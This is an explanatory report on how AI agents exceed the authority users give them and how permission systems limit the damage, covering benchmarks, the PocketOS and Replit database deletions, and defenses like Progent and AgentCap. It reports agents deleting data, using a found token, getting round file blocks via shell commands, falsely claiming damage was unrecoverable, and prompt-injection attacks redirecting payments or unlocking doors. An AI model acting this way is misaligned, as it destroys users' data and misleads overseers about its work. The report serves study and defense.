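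Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how well either system detects misuse. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Their participation is good evidence that large companies will accept the design, but it doesn't show that the design catches attackers.

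The misuse Anthropic names is also far from most employers' everyday concerns. The teller who snoops on her ex-husband is using her own credentials and isn't building a weapon, so the bank has to prevent or detect that kind of misuse with its own permissions and logs.

### Stronger models for vetted customers

The lab's safeguards get in the way of some work. To find out whether a flaw in its software is dangerous, a security team may need a model that will write a working attack. Fable 5 can block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model. Forrester, citing Anthropic, says this happens in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without some of those safeguards. In June, Anthropic limited it to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which companies test Anthropic's most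 advanced models against their own systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. The current Mythos 5.2 is also open only to approved partners.

Anthropic was making such exceptions by May 2025, when it allowed some users to work with models whose output its classifiers did not restrict. In February 2026, OpenAI started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals could verify their identity and a company could request access for its whole team.

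When a lab approves a whole company or team, the company's own permissions determine which employees can use the stronger model. Suppose the bank gets access to Mythos for the six people who test its defenses. If an administrator adds the model to the default role by mistake, tellers in 50 branches can use it to write attacks. Anthropic's public page on covered models does not require partners to restrict access by role, screen individual employees or add approval gates, though its contracts with partners may. Delegated screening can fail. Anthropic found that outside vendors had inadequately vetted many of the roughly 50,000 contractors who had unfiltered access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

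Anthropic appears to monitor these partners more closely. Its 30-day retention rule covers every Mythos model, and its page lists only Fable models under the temporary zero-retention option, although Willing's headline mentions Mythos. This makes sense because monitoring has to catch more misuse when a model refuses fewer requests.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Most customers accept a lab's usage policy and argue about privacy. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which was using Anthropic's Claude on classified networks, objected to the usage policy and wanted its contract to allow any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

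The department argued that it already had to obey the law and its own rules, and that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. It denied wanting to use Claude for illegal surveillance. One of its own directives requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The department maintained that these internal controls were enough and that it was responsible for using the model lawfully.

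Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement on February 26 that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and a model can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He also argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. An internal rule that makes this use lawful would not make the models more reliable, and the department can change its own directives without asking Anthropic.

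The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

Both sides had a reasonable point. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army operates, and it has courts and a legislature to check it, which a bank's security team does not. But a customer's internal controls enforce the customer's own rules, so they don't help a lab that objects to what those rules allow. Even with its exceptions, Anthropic would have depended largely on the department to keep its promise, because a lab probably sees little of what happens on a classified network.

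### Models that companies run themselves

A company can avoid this kind of dispute by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and running it on its own servers. The license may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see prompts that violate it and has no account to suspend. The company can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

For the bank, this solves the problem of sharing customer data with a lab, but it leaves nobody outside the bank looking for stolen credentials or an agent that has begun attacking other systems. The bank would need its own classifiers, a stored record of prompts, and people to review the alerts. If it rents the same open-weight model from a cloud provider, the provider may do some of this monitoring, depending on the contract.

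## Do AI agents stay within the authority they are given?

A classifier that detects attacks would miss some of the damage an agent does. Suppose a loan officer tells the bank's agent to "tidy up the stale mortgage applications," meaning that she wants a list of applicants who have stopped responding. The agent instead deletes 60 applications, using a permission that an administrator gave it for another task.

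The agent was able to delete the applications but had no authority to do so. Its credentials and tools let it take any action the bank's systems permit, a set we can call $P$. The loan officer's request authorized a smaller set, $T$, which includes what she asked for and whatever she would plainly agree to as part of it. The agent oversteps when it does something in $P$ but outside $T$. The bank's software can enforce $P$, but it can't enforce $T$ because it has no record of which actions her request authorized.

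*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the law of agency, under which a person acting for someone else must stay within the assigned scope, whether or not exceeding it causes harm. In the paper's example, a woman asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list but has already deleted a few emails. They were only promotions, so she lost nothing of value, but she had not let the agent decide what to delete.

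Ordinary language leaves $T$ vague because people state the result they want and leave out most of the limits. "Stale" has no cutoff date, and "tidy up" could mean sort or delete. The loan officer also can't list everything the agent shouldn't do, since she won't have thought of most of it. Even careful readers disagree about what an instruction allows. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human grader thought the extra details went beyond the request, but an AI grader didn't.

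### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built the AuthorizationBench benchmark to measure how often agents overstep their authority. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions, taken from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. Each case became a test with an instruction, criteria for finishing the job, and one or more out-of-bounds actions. They then expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, travel and health care, by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure.

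Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) each attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks. A framework is the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions and carries out the actions it requests. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework.

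Zhang and colleagues go too far when they infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. Every task in their study contains something that might lead an agent to overstep, such as a shortcut that is quicker than the proper procedure, or an old instruction in the agent's memory that no longer applies. Most of a loan officer's requests probably contain nothing of the kind. The researchers also left access controls open on purpose, so that any attempt to overstep would succeed and they could observe it. The 19.2% therefore measures how often agents overstep when nothing stops them, and a bank with narrow permissions would block some of the same attempts.

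Other features of the test lower the figure. The graders counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so an agent that overstepped in some unforeseen way passed. Runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the figure excludes anything that might go wrong on a job that runs overnight.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI agents overstepped their authority more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. They made 87 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair had the same setting and stakes. One contained a malicious injection, such as a hidden command or a forged approval. The other contained benign pressure, such as a colleague without authority saying that the step was fine. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% of runs with benign pressure, and the rate was higher under benign pressure for each of the four models.

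One plausible reason is that developers have trained models to distrust commands in emails and web pages, while a helpful colleague gives them no reason to be suspicious. The result doesn't show that injection is less dangerous, because these injections were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep trying and will pick the most damaging action available. But the result does mean a bank can't solve the problem just by filtering out hostile text.

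Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the 6,327 tasks they completed, almost exactly the overall rate. A company that checked only whether the work was done would therefore have missed 1,209 runs that broke the user's limits. More reasoning made little difference on average, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

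Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not ask. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this difference as cause and effect, so it does not establish that companies would reduce overstepping by making agents ask more. This is partly because the user in the study was a program that always replied and always refused anything out of bounds, whereas a real manager may be unavailable or tired of approving requests. In 214 of the 313 runs in which the agent both asked a question and overstepped, it asked only after it had already overstepped.

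The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, about 47% of the task-configuration combinations would have included at least one run that overstepped, since $1-(1-0.192)^3 \approx 0.47$, but only 24.3% did. Agents seem to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks rather than at random. This is fairly good news for a company that tests an agent before using it, because a few trials of a dangerous task are likely to reveal the problem, if the company thinks of trying that task.

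### Overeager coding agents

Coding agents write and run software, often on a programmer's own machine with the programmer's access. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these agents exceed their authority when given harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest, but Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

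The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and Qu and colleagues recorded about 7,500 runs across four coding agents and six models. They counted an action as overeager if the request didn't authorize it and it either changed something or read a file marked as sensitive. They scored the runs using fixed rules. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the rules had caught every overeager one, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all of one type.

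One study measured how often agents overstep when the user does and doesn't spell out the limits. It used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user consented to. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the block, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios without it. Removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for a third model.

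This suggests that a bank should write limits into its agents' instructions, since doing so takes almost no effort. The size of the effect is much less certain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and when they varied four other features of the scenarios at once, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Scores on the 76 scenarios were also unstable, with one combination of agent and model scoring 21.1% on one version and 6.6% on another.

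Results on the benchmark also differed widely between products. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source framework that stops to ask before continuing. Qu and colleagues concluded that the framework affects overstepping more than the model does.

That result is hard to turn into advice about which product to buy, because a follow-up by some of the same researchers reversed the order of two frameworks. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four frameworks with five models and found overeager behavior in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The highest rate, 57.2%, was for OpenHands with GLM-5. With MiniMax models, OpenHands had overstepped far less often than OpenAI's Codex CLI in the first benchmark, at 0.2% against 6.6%, but in the second it overstepped about 2.4 times as often as Codex CLI. The model versions differed between the benchmarks.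 The second benchmark also flagged any file that the agent added or deleted without being asked, which may count against a framework that leaves scratch files behind.

SNARE's overall figure is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but this is a coincidence. SNARE adapts during testing to run more of the kinds of scenario that make an agent overstep, so its rate is high by design. The two benchmarks also differ on whether the framework or the model matters more. In SNARE, the framework accounts for 56% of the variation between combinations and the model for 21%. In AuthorizationBench, the three frameworks average between 18.1% and 19.7%, while the models range from 15.4% to 23.7%. A bank choosing an agent would learn more from testing its own configuration on its own tasks than from any of these rankings.

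### Causes in 290 reports of damaged files

Agents overstep their authority in laboratory benchmarks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers what users have reported from real work, using 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 point out a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

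The causes fall into three groups, depending on who or what failed: the model, the framework that was supposed to restrain it, or the user who was supposed to supervise it. A report can have several causes, so the counts add up to more than the 290 reports.

| What failed | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
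| Framework | 218 | Safeguards that didn't work (147), policies too rigid for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval switched on (80), approval requests that explained too little (31) |

Some of the wrong actions came from misunderstanding the scope of a request. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Others were familiar programming mistakes. An agent trying to remove a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

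For a company that relies on written rules, the most relevant reports are those in which models failed to follow instructions. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction it had. In another 28, the framework had shortened a long session to save space and removed the instruction from the model's working text, so even a better model could not have followed it.

Many of the framework failures happen because the framework checks one route to a file and leaves another open. It might block the agent's built-in tool for reading a file but still let the agent print the same file with an ordinary shell command. Zhong and colleagues found such loopholes in 77 reports. At the bank, this would be like refusing the agent a customer's file in the loan software but leaving the database open to it.

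Agents also did not reliably report damage. Where a report of an incident or attack recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the damage and apologized, and 11% gave a false account of it. In 40% of cases where the outcome was known, there were losses that nobody could fully recover.

The counts partly reflect where the reports came from. Zhong and colleagues found 205 of the 290 on GitHub, where programmers report software defects. This probably inflates the share blamed on the framework, because people rarely file defect reports about their own carelessness.

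### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, it lost its production database, which its customers depended on, in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When the agent hit a problem with a credential, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

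Nobody had given the agent a credential for this. It found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it turned out to give access to everything in his Railway account. The agent's standing rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing in Railway's system enforced that rule.

The missing check was a delay before deletions through the API became permanent. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explained that a volume deleted through the company's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway had reason to know this was dangerous. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for any copy of a database from before the evening of April 13, and an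 employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

Crane and Railway disagree about how far customers could restrict Railway's tokens. Crane wrote that the tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already create a token for a single project and restrict it to one environment, though he admitted that the process didn't make this choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would probably have protected the production database. But Crane was right that his task needed a narrower token, because none of the three kinds on Abdelwahab's list can be limited to changing domains. Railway's remaining option, OAuth, allows finer permissions, but the company designed it for outside apps.

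They also differ on the backups. According to Crane, Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so both were deleted, and he had to restore a copy that was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. For more than 30 hours, Crane did not know whether any of these copies could help him. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the recovery took less than an hour, which can only be true counting from when Railway's chief executive stepped in.

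Crane's post became famous for the agent's "confession," in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of what went wrong. The token's scope and the command itself, which both Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce, are much better evidence. Crane draws a sounder lesson elsewhere in the post, that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

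### Replit, July 2025

The earlier accident happened while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. The agent didn't have to look for a credential because, according to SaaStr, it already had direct access to the production database. Lemkin's team had assumed that the test version of the app used a separate database, but there was only one. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on live business data.

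Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The freeze was only an instruction, so the database did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV (2025) that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible." Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to Fortune (2025), the company also introduced a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the live code.

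The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the damage. In a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduced, he wrote that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. Replit had already written in its documentation, which The Stack (2025) quoted, that a rollback included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could restore.

Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune says Lemkin did it manually. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes Fast Company's interview with Masad, credits Replit. Both may be describing Lemkin's use of Replit's rollback feature.

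### What incident collections can show

Several organizations collect reports of accidents like these, which are useful for finding cases but less reliable on the details. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, lists "significant data loss" and is dated April 27, the day Crane announced the recovery. Research papers have the same problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* cites the Replit accident as the destruction of more than 1,200 records without mentioning that they were recovered. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports, records that the Replit agent was wrong about the rollback.

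A single well-documented case can show that a particular failure happens and which check would have interrupted it. The PocketOS case shows that an agent may pick up a stray token and use it, which is reason enough for a company to search its own files for tokens. A collection of cases can also show that a failure recurs, as with the 77 loopholes that Zhong and colleagues found.

Incident reports can't show how often agents cause accidents. If agents carry out $N$ tasks, a fraction $p$ of the tasks end in an accident, and people report a fraction $r$ of the accidents, a complete collection of reports will contain $Npr$ cases. We know only that product, not $p$ itself. Zhong and colleagues' 158 confirmed incidents could come from 316 accidents if people reported half of them, or from 158,000 if they reported one in a thousand. The reporting fraction also varies with the kind of accident. A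 founder who loses his database will post about it, while a bank whose agent emailed the wrong 40 customers will probably tell only its lawyers and regulators.

The security vendor Cyera has collected 188 cases, which are best treated as leads to investigate. Cyera sells protection against such accidents, so it has a reason to include doubtful cases. Researchers would need to trace each case to a first-hand account before treating it as good evidence about causes.

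An organization that deploys agents is better placed to calculate their accident rate, because it knows how many tasks they ran, but it still has to notice the accidents. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user found out, 83% of users noticed at once, and the rest found out later or not at all. Accidents that nobody noticed would rarely have been reported.

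## Does narrowing permissions limit the damage?

A bank that can't count its agent's accidents can still limit the damage each one does. If the mortgage agent has no permission to delete applications, it can't delete 60 of them when asked to tidy them up, whether it misreads the request, obeys a hidden instruction or means to do harm. The hard part for the bank is knowing which permissions the work needs.

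### Why the check has to run outside the model

Narrowing permissions means shrinking $P$, the actions an agent's credentials and tools allow, until little of it lies outside $T$, the actions the request authorizes. Adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "tellers may not see mortgage files," does not change $P$.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested access rules written into the prompt, using questions from five company departments. Attackers who claimed a role they didn't have succeeded about 90% of the time without the rules and 28% to 31% of the time with them. The three models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably resist better. But a database that checks access tokens would have refused all of these requests.

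Training helps in the same partial way. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that training raised by 34 percentage points the share of tasks an agent finished without using excess authority. The trained and untrained models had the same written rules, so the training taught the agent to apply them. The paper acknowledges that training doesn't provide the kind of guarantee a permission gate does.

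An outside check works only if every route to the data passes through it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system that can sit between an agent and its external tools. When placed there, it can't control tools built into the agent. An agent also effectively has the permissions of any credential it can find, as happened at PocketOS.

The check also has to use information that shows what an action does. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that rules about clicks and keystrokes make no sense for an agent that works through a browser, because one click might open a page and the next might send a payment. They discuss a system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce, which show the difference.

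### An experiment with 600 tasks

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how far a made-up company with six departments could shrink $P$. The dataset contains 600 tasks, each labeled with the fewest permissions needed to complete it, out of a possible 15. A language model produced the labels from the company's written policy, and an expert's independent labels matched the model's almost completely.

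The baseline agent holds all 15 permissions for every task. Role limits reduce these to the ones the agent's department may use. Before work starts, a classifier then reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks in about 14 minutes. The results come from the other 100 tasks.

Noyan sorted the permissions into three tiers of risk. The four most dangerous, which include reading the company database, count 3 points each. Eight count 2 points and three count 1 point, so an agent with everything scores

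$$4 \times 3 + 8 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 31.$$

| Arrangement | Average points removed | Points left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0 | 31 | 0% |
| Role limits | 8.65 | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Role limits and task classifier | 26.15 | 4.85 | 84.4% |

For the many companies that already have role limits, the useful comparison is between the last two rows. The classifier removed 17.5 of the 22.35 points that role limits had left, or 78%. Roles fit agents poorly because a role has to cover everything a loan officer might do in a year, while an agent is doing one task. A company can't change an employee's permissions every ten minutes, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it immediately and set the agent's permissions to match.

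At the setting Noyan recommends, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the tasks, or 23% with role limits added. It therefore failed to meet the 10% limit that Noyan had set beforehand for a system a company could really use. The test set was small, and sampling error alone would put the true rate anywhere from about 14% to 30%, but even the low end is above the limit.

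A looser setting would block fewer tasks and leave more exposed. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, with six examples in its prompt and no special training. At the setting Noyan used to compare the two models, Haiku withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small classifier. But Haiku also granted more unneeded permissions, worth 1.12 points per task against 0.63. No setting of either model met Noyan's standard, which also required a minimum level of precision.

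### What the exposure score leaves out

The 84.4% figure counts every permission the system removed, including those a task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100% but be useless. In Noyan's results, adding role limits to the classifier raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4%, and the whole gain came from two tasks in which the limits removed a permission the task required.

The score can't sensibly reach 100% either. Of the 4.85 points left at the end, only about half a point came from permissions the task didn't need. The agent needed the other permissions to do its work, and an attacker who took control of the agent could use all of them.

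A mechanism that removes 85% of the weighted exposure doesn't necessarily close 85% of the security risk, though Noyan writes that in effect it does. The weights of 3, 2 and 1 are a convention, and reading a bank's whole customer database may well be a hundred times worse than misusing a harmless tool. An attacker also needs only one or two useful permissions. Every task in the dataset was legitimate, so we can't tell from the experiment how many attacks the system would have stopped. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who could alter the task description might get the classifier to grant too much access.

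The errors suggest where to improve. Permission to read the database made up 34% of the risk from unneeded permissions. It covers both looking up a product code and copying every customer's income, and no classifier can allow one without the other if the company offers only a single permission. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier. For the bank, this means replacing "read the customer database" with something like "read this applicant's file."

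### Systems that check each tool call

Other researchers have tested permission systems under attack. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers try to redirect it with prompt injections. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 task-attack pairs. Attack success is the share of those pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

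Progent checks the name and inputs of every tool call against a set of rules and blocks anything the rules don't allow. A language model writes the rules from the user's request. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed, so at first the agent may only search for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, which requires more permissions. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The rules don't allow sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

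The difficulty is that the legitimate to-do list and the hidden instruction both reach the agent by email, and following either one requires new permissions. Progent compares each new set of rules with the old one. It automatically applies updates that only remove permissions and holds any that add permissions for approval. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. Much of the protection therefore came from the model that wrote the rules, since the software would have accepted any permission that model proposed.

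*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a check on where the inputs to a tool call came from. Suppose the bank's agent is about to pay a bill. The system checks whether the recipient appears in the user's request or another trusted source. If the recipient appears only in text that an outsider could have written, the system refuses the payment, even though the agent has permission to make payments. Each approved call gets its own short-lived token, and the checking takes less than a thousandth of a second.

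Suresh and Gao ran Progent on the same 949 attacks. Both systems cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o to about 5%, but the agent completed 74.9% of its tasks under attack with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent. Progent's automatically written rules often blocked legitimate calls whose inputs the rule-writing model hadn't foreseen. The comparison somewhat favors AgentCap, because Suresh and Gao wrote its rules for each area after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, while a bank would have to write rules for requests that nobody has made yet. Suresh and Gao also restored two attack goals that Progent's published code leaves out, which may partly explain why Progent did worse here than in its developers' own test.

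*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that instead tracks how information moves, using a graph of which tools and agents passed information to which. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, meaning fixed rules that apply to every program and that neither the user nor the agent can override. Each tool is labeled by how sensitive it is and whether outsiders can influence what it returns. Under one rule, an agent that has read unverified outside content cannot then use a sensitive tool to change anything.

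SEAgent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its usefulness on another benchmark, API-Bank, where it got 68.3% of tool calls right, compared with 73.0% for an undefended agent. The loss may come from SEAgent's memory component, because SEAgent scored about the same as the undefended agent with that component switched off. API-Bank contains no attacks, though, and the rule about outside content could interfere with routine work at a bank, where a mortgage agent spends its day reading customers' emails and then updating their files.

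### Safe because nothing got done

A permission system can also stop attacks by preventing the agent from doing its task. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) therefore counted how often an agent both finished its task and resisted the attack. They tested their own system, MetaPermit, and an older one, CaMeL, which plans all its steps before it reads any untrusted data. They used AgentDojo and 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to find out what to do next as it works.

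With the model Qwen3-235B, CaMeL held attack success to 0.5%, but it completed none of the open-ended tasks under attack because it fixes its plan in advance and can't adapt. MetaPermit stopped every attack and completed 9% to 19% of the open-ended tasks, depending on the type, compared with 45% to 69% for the undefended agent. Open-ended work is much of what companies want agents for, so these results are probably a better guide than the small losses on AgentDojo to how much tight permissions reduce what agents can do.

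| System and model | Tested by | Attack success, without and with the system | Tasks completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, GPT-4o | Suresh and Gao | 45.6%, about 5% | 73.6%, 59.6% |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | Suresh and Gao | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | Suresh and Gao | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
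| SEAgent | Ji and colleagues | 39.1%, 0% | Not comparable (API-Bank) |
| CaMeL, Qwen3-235B | Ma and colleagues | 26.5%, 0.5% | 62.4%, 42.2% |
| MetaPermit, Qwen3-235B | Ma and colleagues | 26.5%, 0% | 62.4%, 50.1% |

The last two rows include the open-ended tasks. Each team tested its own system against attacks written in advance, and Suresh and Gao leave attackers who adapt to the defense for future work. The zeros therefore show only that these attacks failed.

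Harm can still occur when a benchmark records no successful attacks. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. The system cut measured attack success on the banking tasks from about 45% to zero, but hidden instructions still diverted some payments to the account's existing payees. The benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks. Even a reliable gate lets through everything its rules permit. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), adding such a gate still left attack success at 43.6%, down from 98.3%.

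For some tasks, rules that block an attack also block the legitimate request. In a scenario from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner told an agent running on CaMeL to let her daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, so the agent followed the right plan but opened the door to the wrong person. A check like AgentCap's could refuse any ID that comes from a message, but that would also keep the daughter out.

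### What tighter limits cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary company restrictions hinder coding agents when no attacker is present. It tested 12 combinations of agent and model on the same 89 programming tasks, at three levels of strictness. At the strictest level, the agent could reach only approved websites, could write to only a few folders and could not act as the machine's administrator.

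In every combination, the share of tasks completed fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose, by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion but the largest increase in cost. It seems to have kept working on problems until it found a solution the rules allowed.

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under the strictest rules. This can explain at most 7.9 percentage points of the drop in success rates, so most agents also failed tasks they could still have done. They rarely gave up early, and mostly ran out of time or submitted wrong answers. For GPT-5.6 Luna, running in OpenAI's Codex, most of the drop came from the mildest restriction, the loss of administrator rights, which cut its success rate from 71.9% to 56.6%. Adding the other limits lowered it only to 53.9%.

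Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out when a command failed. A company might recover some of the loss by describing the limits in the prompt, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this in their main comparison.

### Permissions that combine

Two permissions can be harmless separately and dangerous together. To leak confidential data, an agent needs both access to it, such as permission to read the customer database, and a way to send it out, such as email. Adding up points for each permission, as Noyan's score does, doesn't account for the risk of combining them.

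Noyan also tried rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests. The rules added nothing when the classifier was working, because it had already separated the pairs. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The data team was the worst case. Its role allowed both reading uploaded files and making web requests, so the rule took away web requests from all its tasks, including 28 that never touched an uploaded file. A rule that blocked one permission only after an agent had used the other would have spared nearly all the blocked tasks, but Noyan didn't test it.

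Two permissions that are dangerous together can belong to different agents. Suppose one of the bank's agents can read customer files and save notes in a shared folder, and another can read that folder and email people outside the bank. Neither agent can email customer files to a stranger on its own, but together they can, and a reviewer who checks each agent separately will miss this. With $n$ agents there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of agents to check, so a bank with 40 agents has 780 pairs, not counting longer chains.

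*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping these connections between agents. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messaging allows influence in both directions, because even an agent that only takes orders sends back results, which can contain hidden instructions. An agent can also pose a risk without touching any data itself, for example if it can approve others' access to payroll.

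A map with every link would be too crowded to use, so Parisel ranks them by how far apart in the company the connected permissions lie. The distance between two actions is

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and $F$ runs from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the data. Ignoring sensitivity, two actions in different divisions have only the whole company in common, so $D=0$ and $d=1/2$. Two actions in the same division have $D=1$ and $d=1/8$. The company picks a threshold and examines the links above it. This is a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but the numbers are choices rather than measurements, and Parisel offers a worked example instead of an experiment.

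Ji and colleagues demonstrated this danger in a home system with several agents. A user installs a web-search agent from an outside source, and it contains hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door before every search. The search agent has no permission to unlock the door, but the lock agent does and opens it, which makes the lock agent a confused deputy. SEAgent blocks this because its graph records that the request began with an unverified agent. The evidence is a single worked case, however. Ji and colleagues also ran a larger test with many agents, but they left the access rules switched off and measured only speed and task success.

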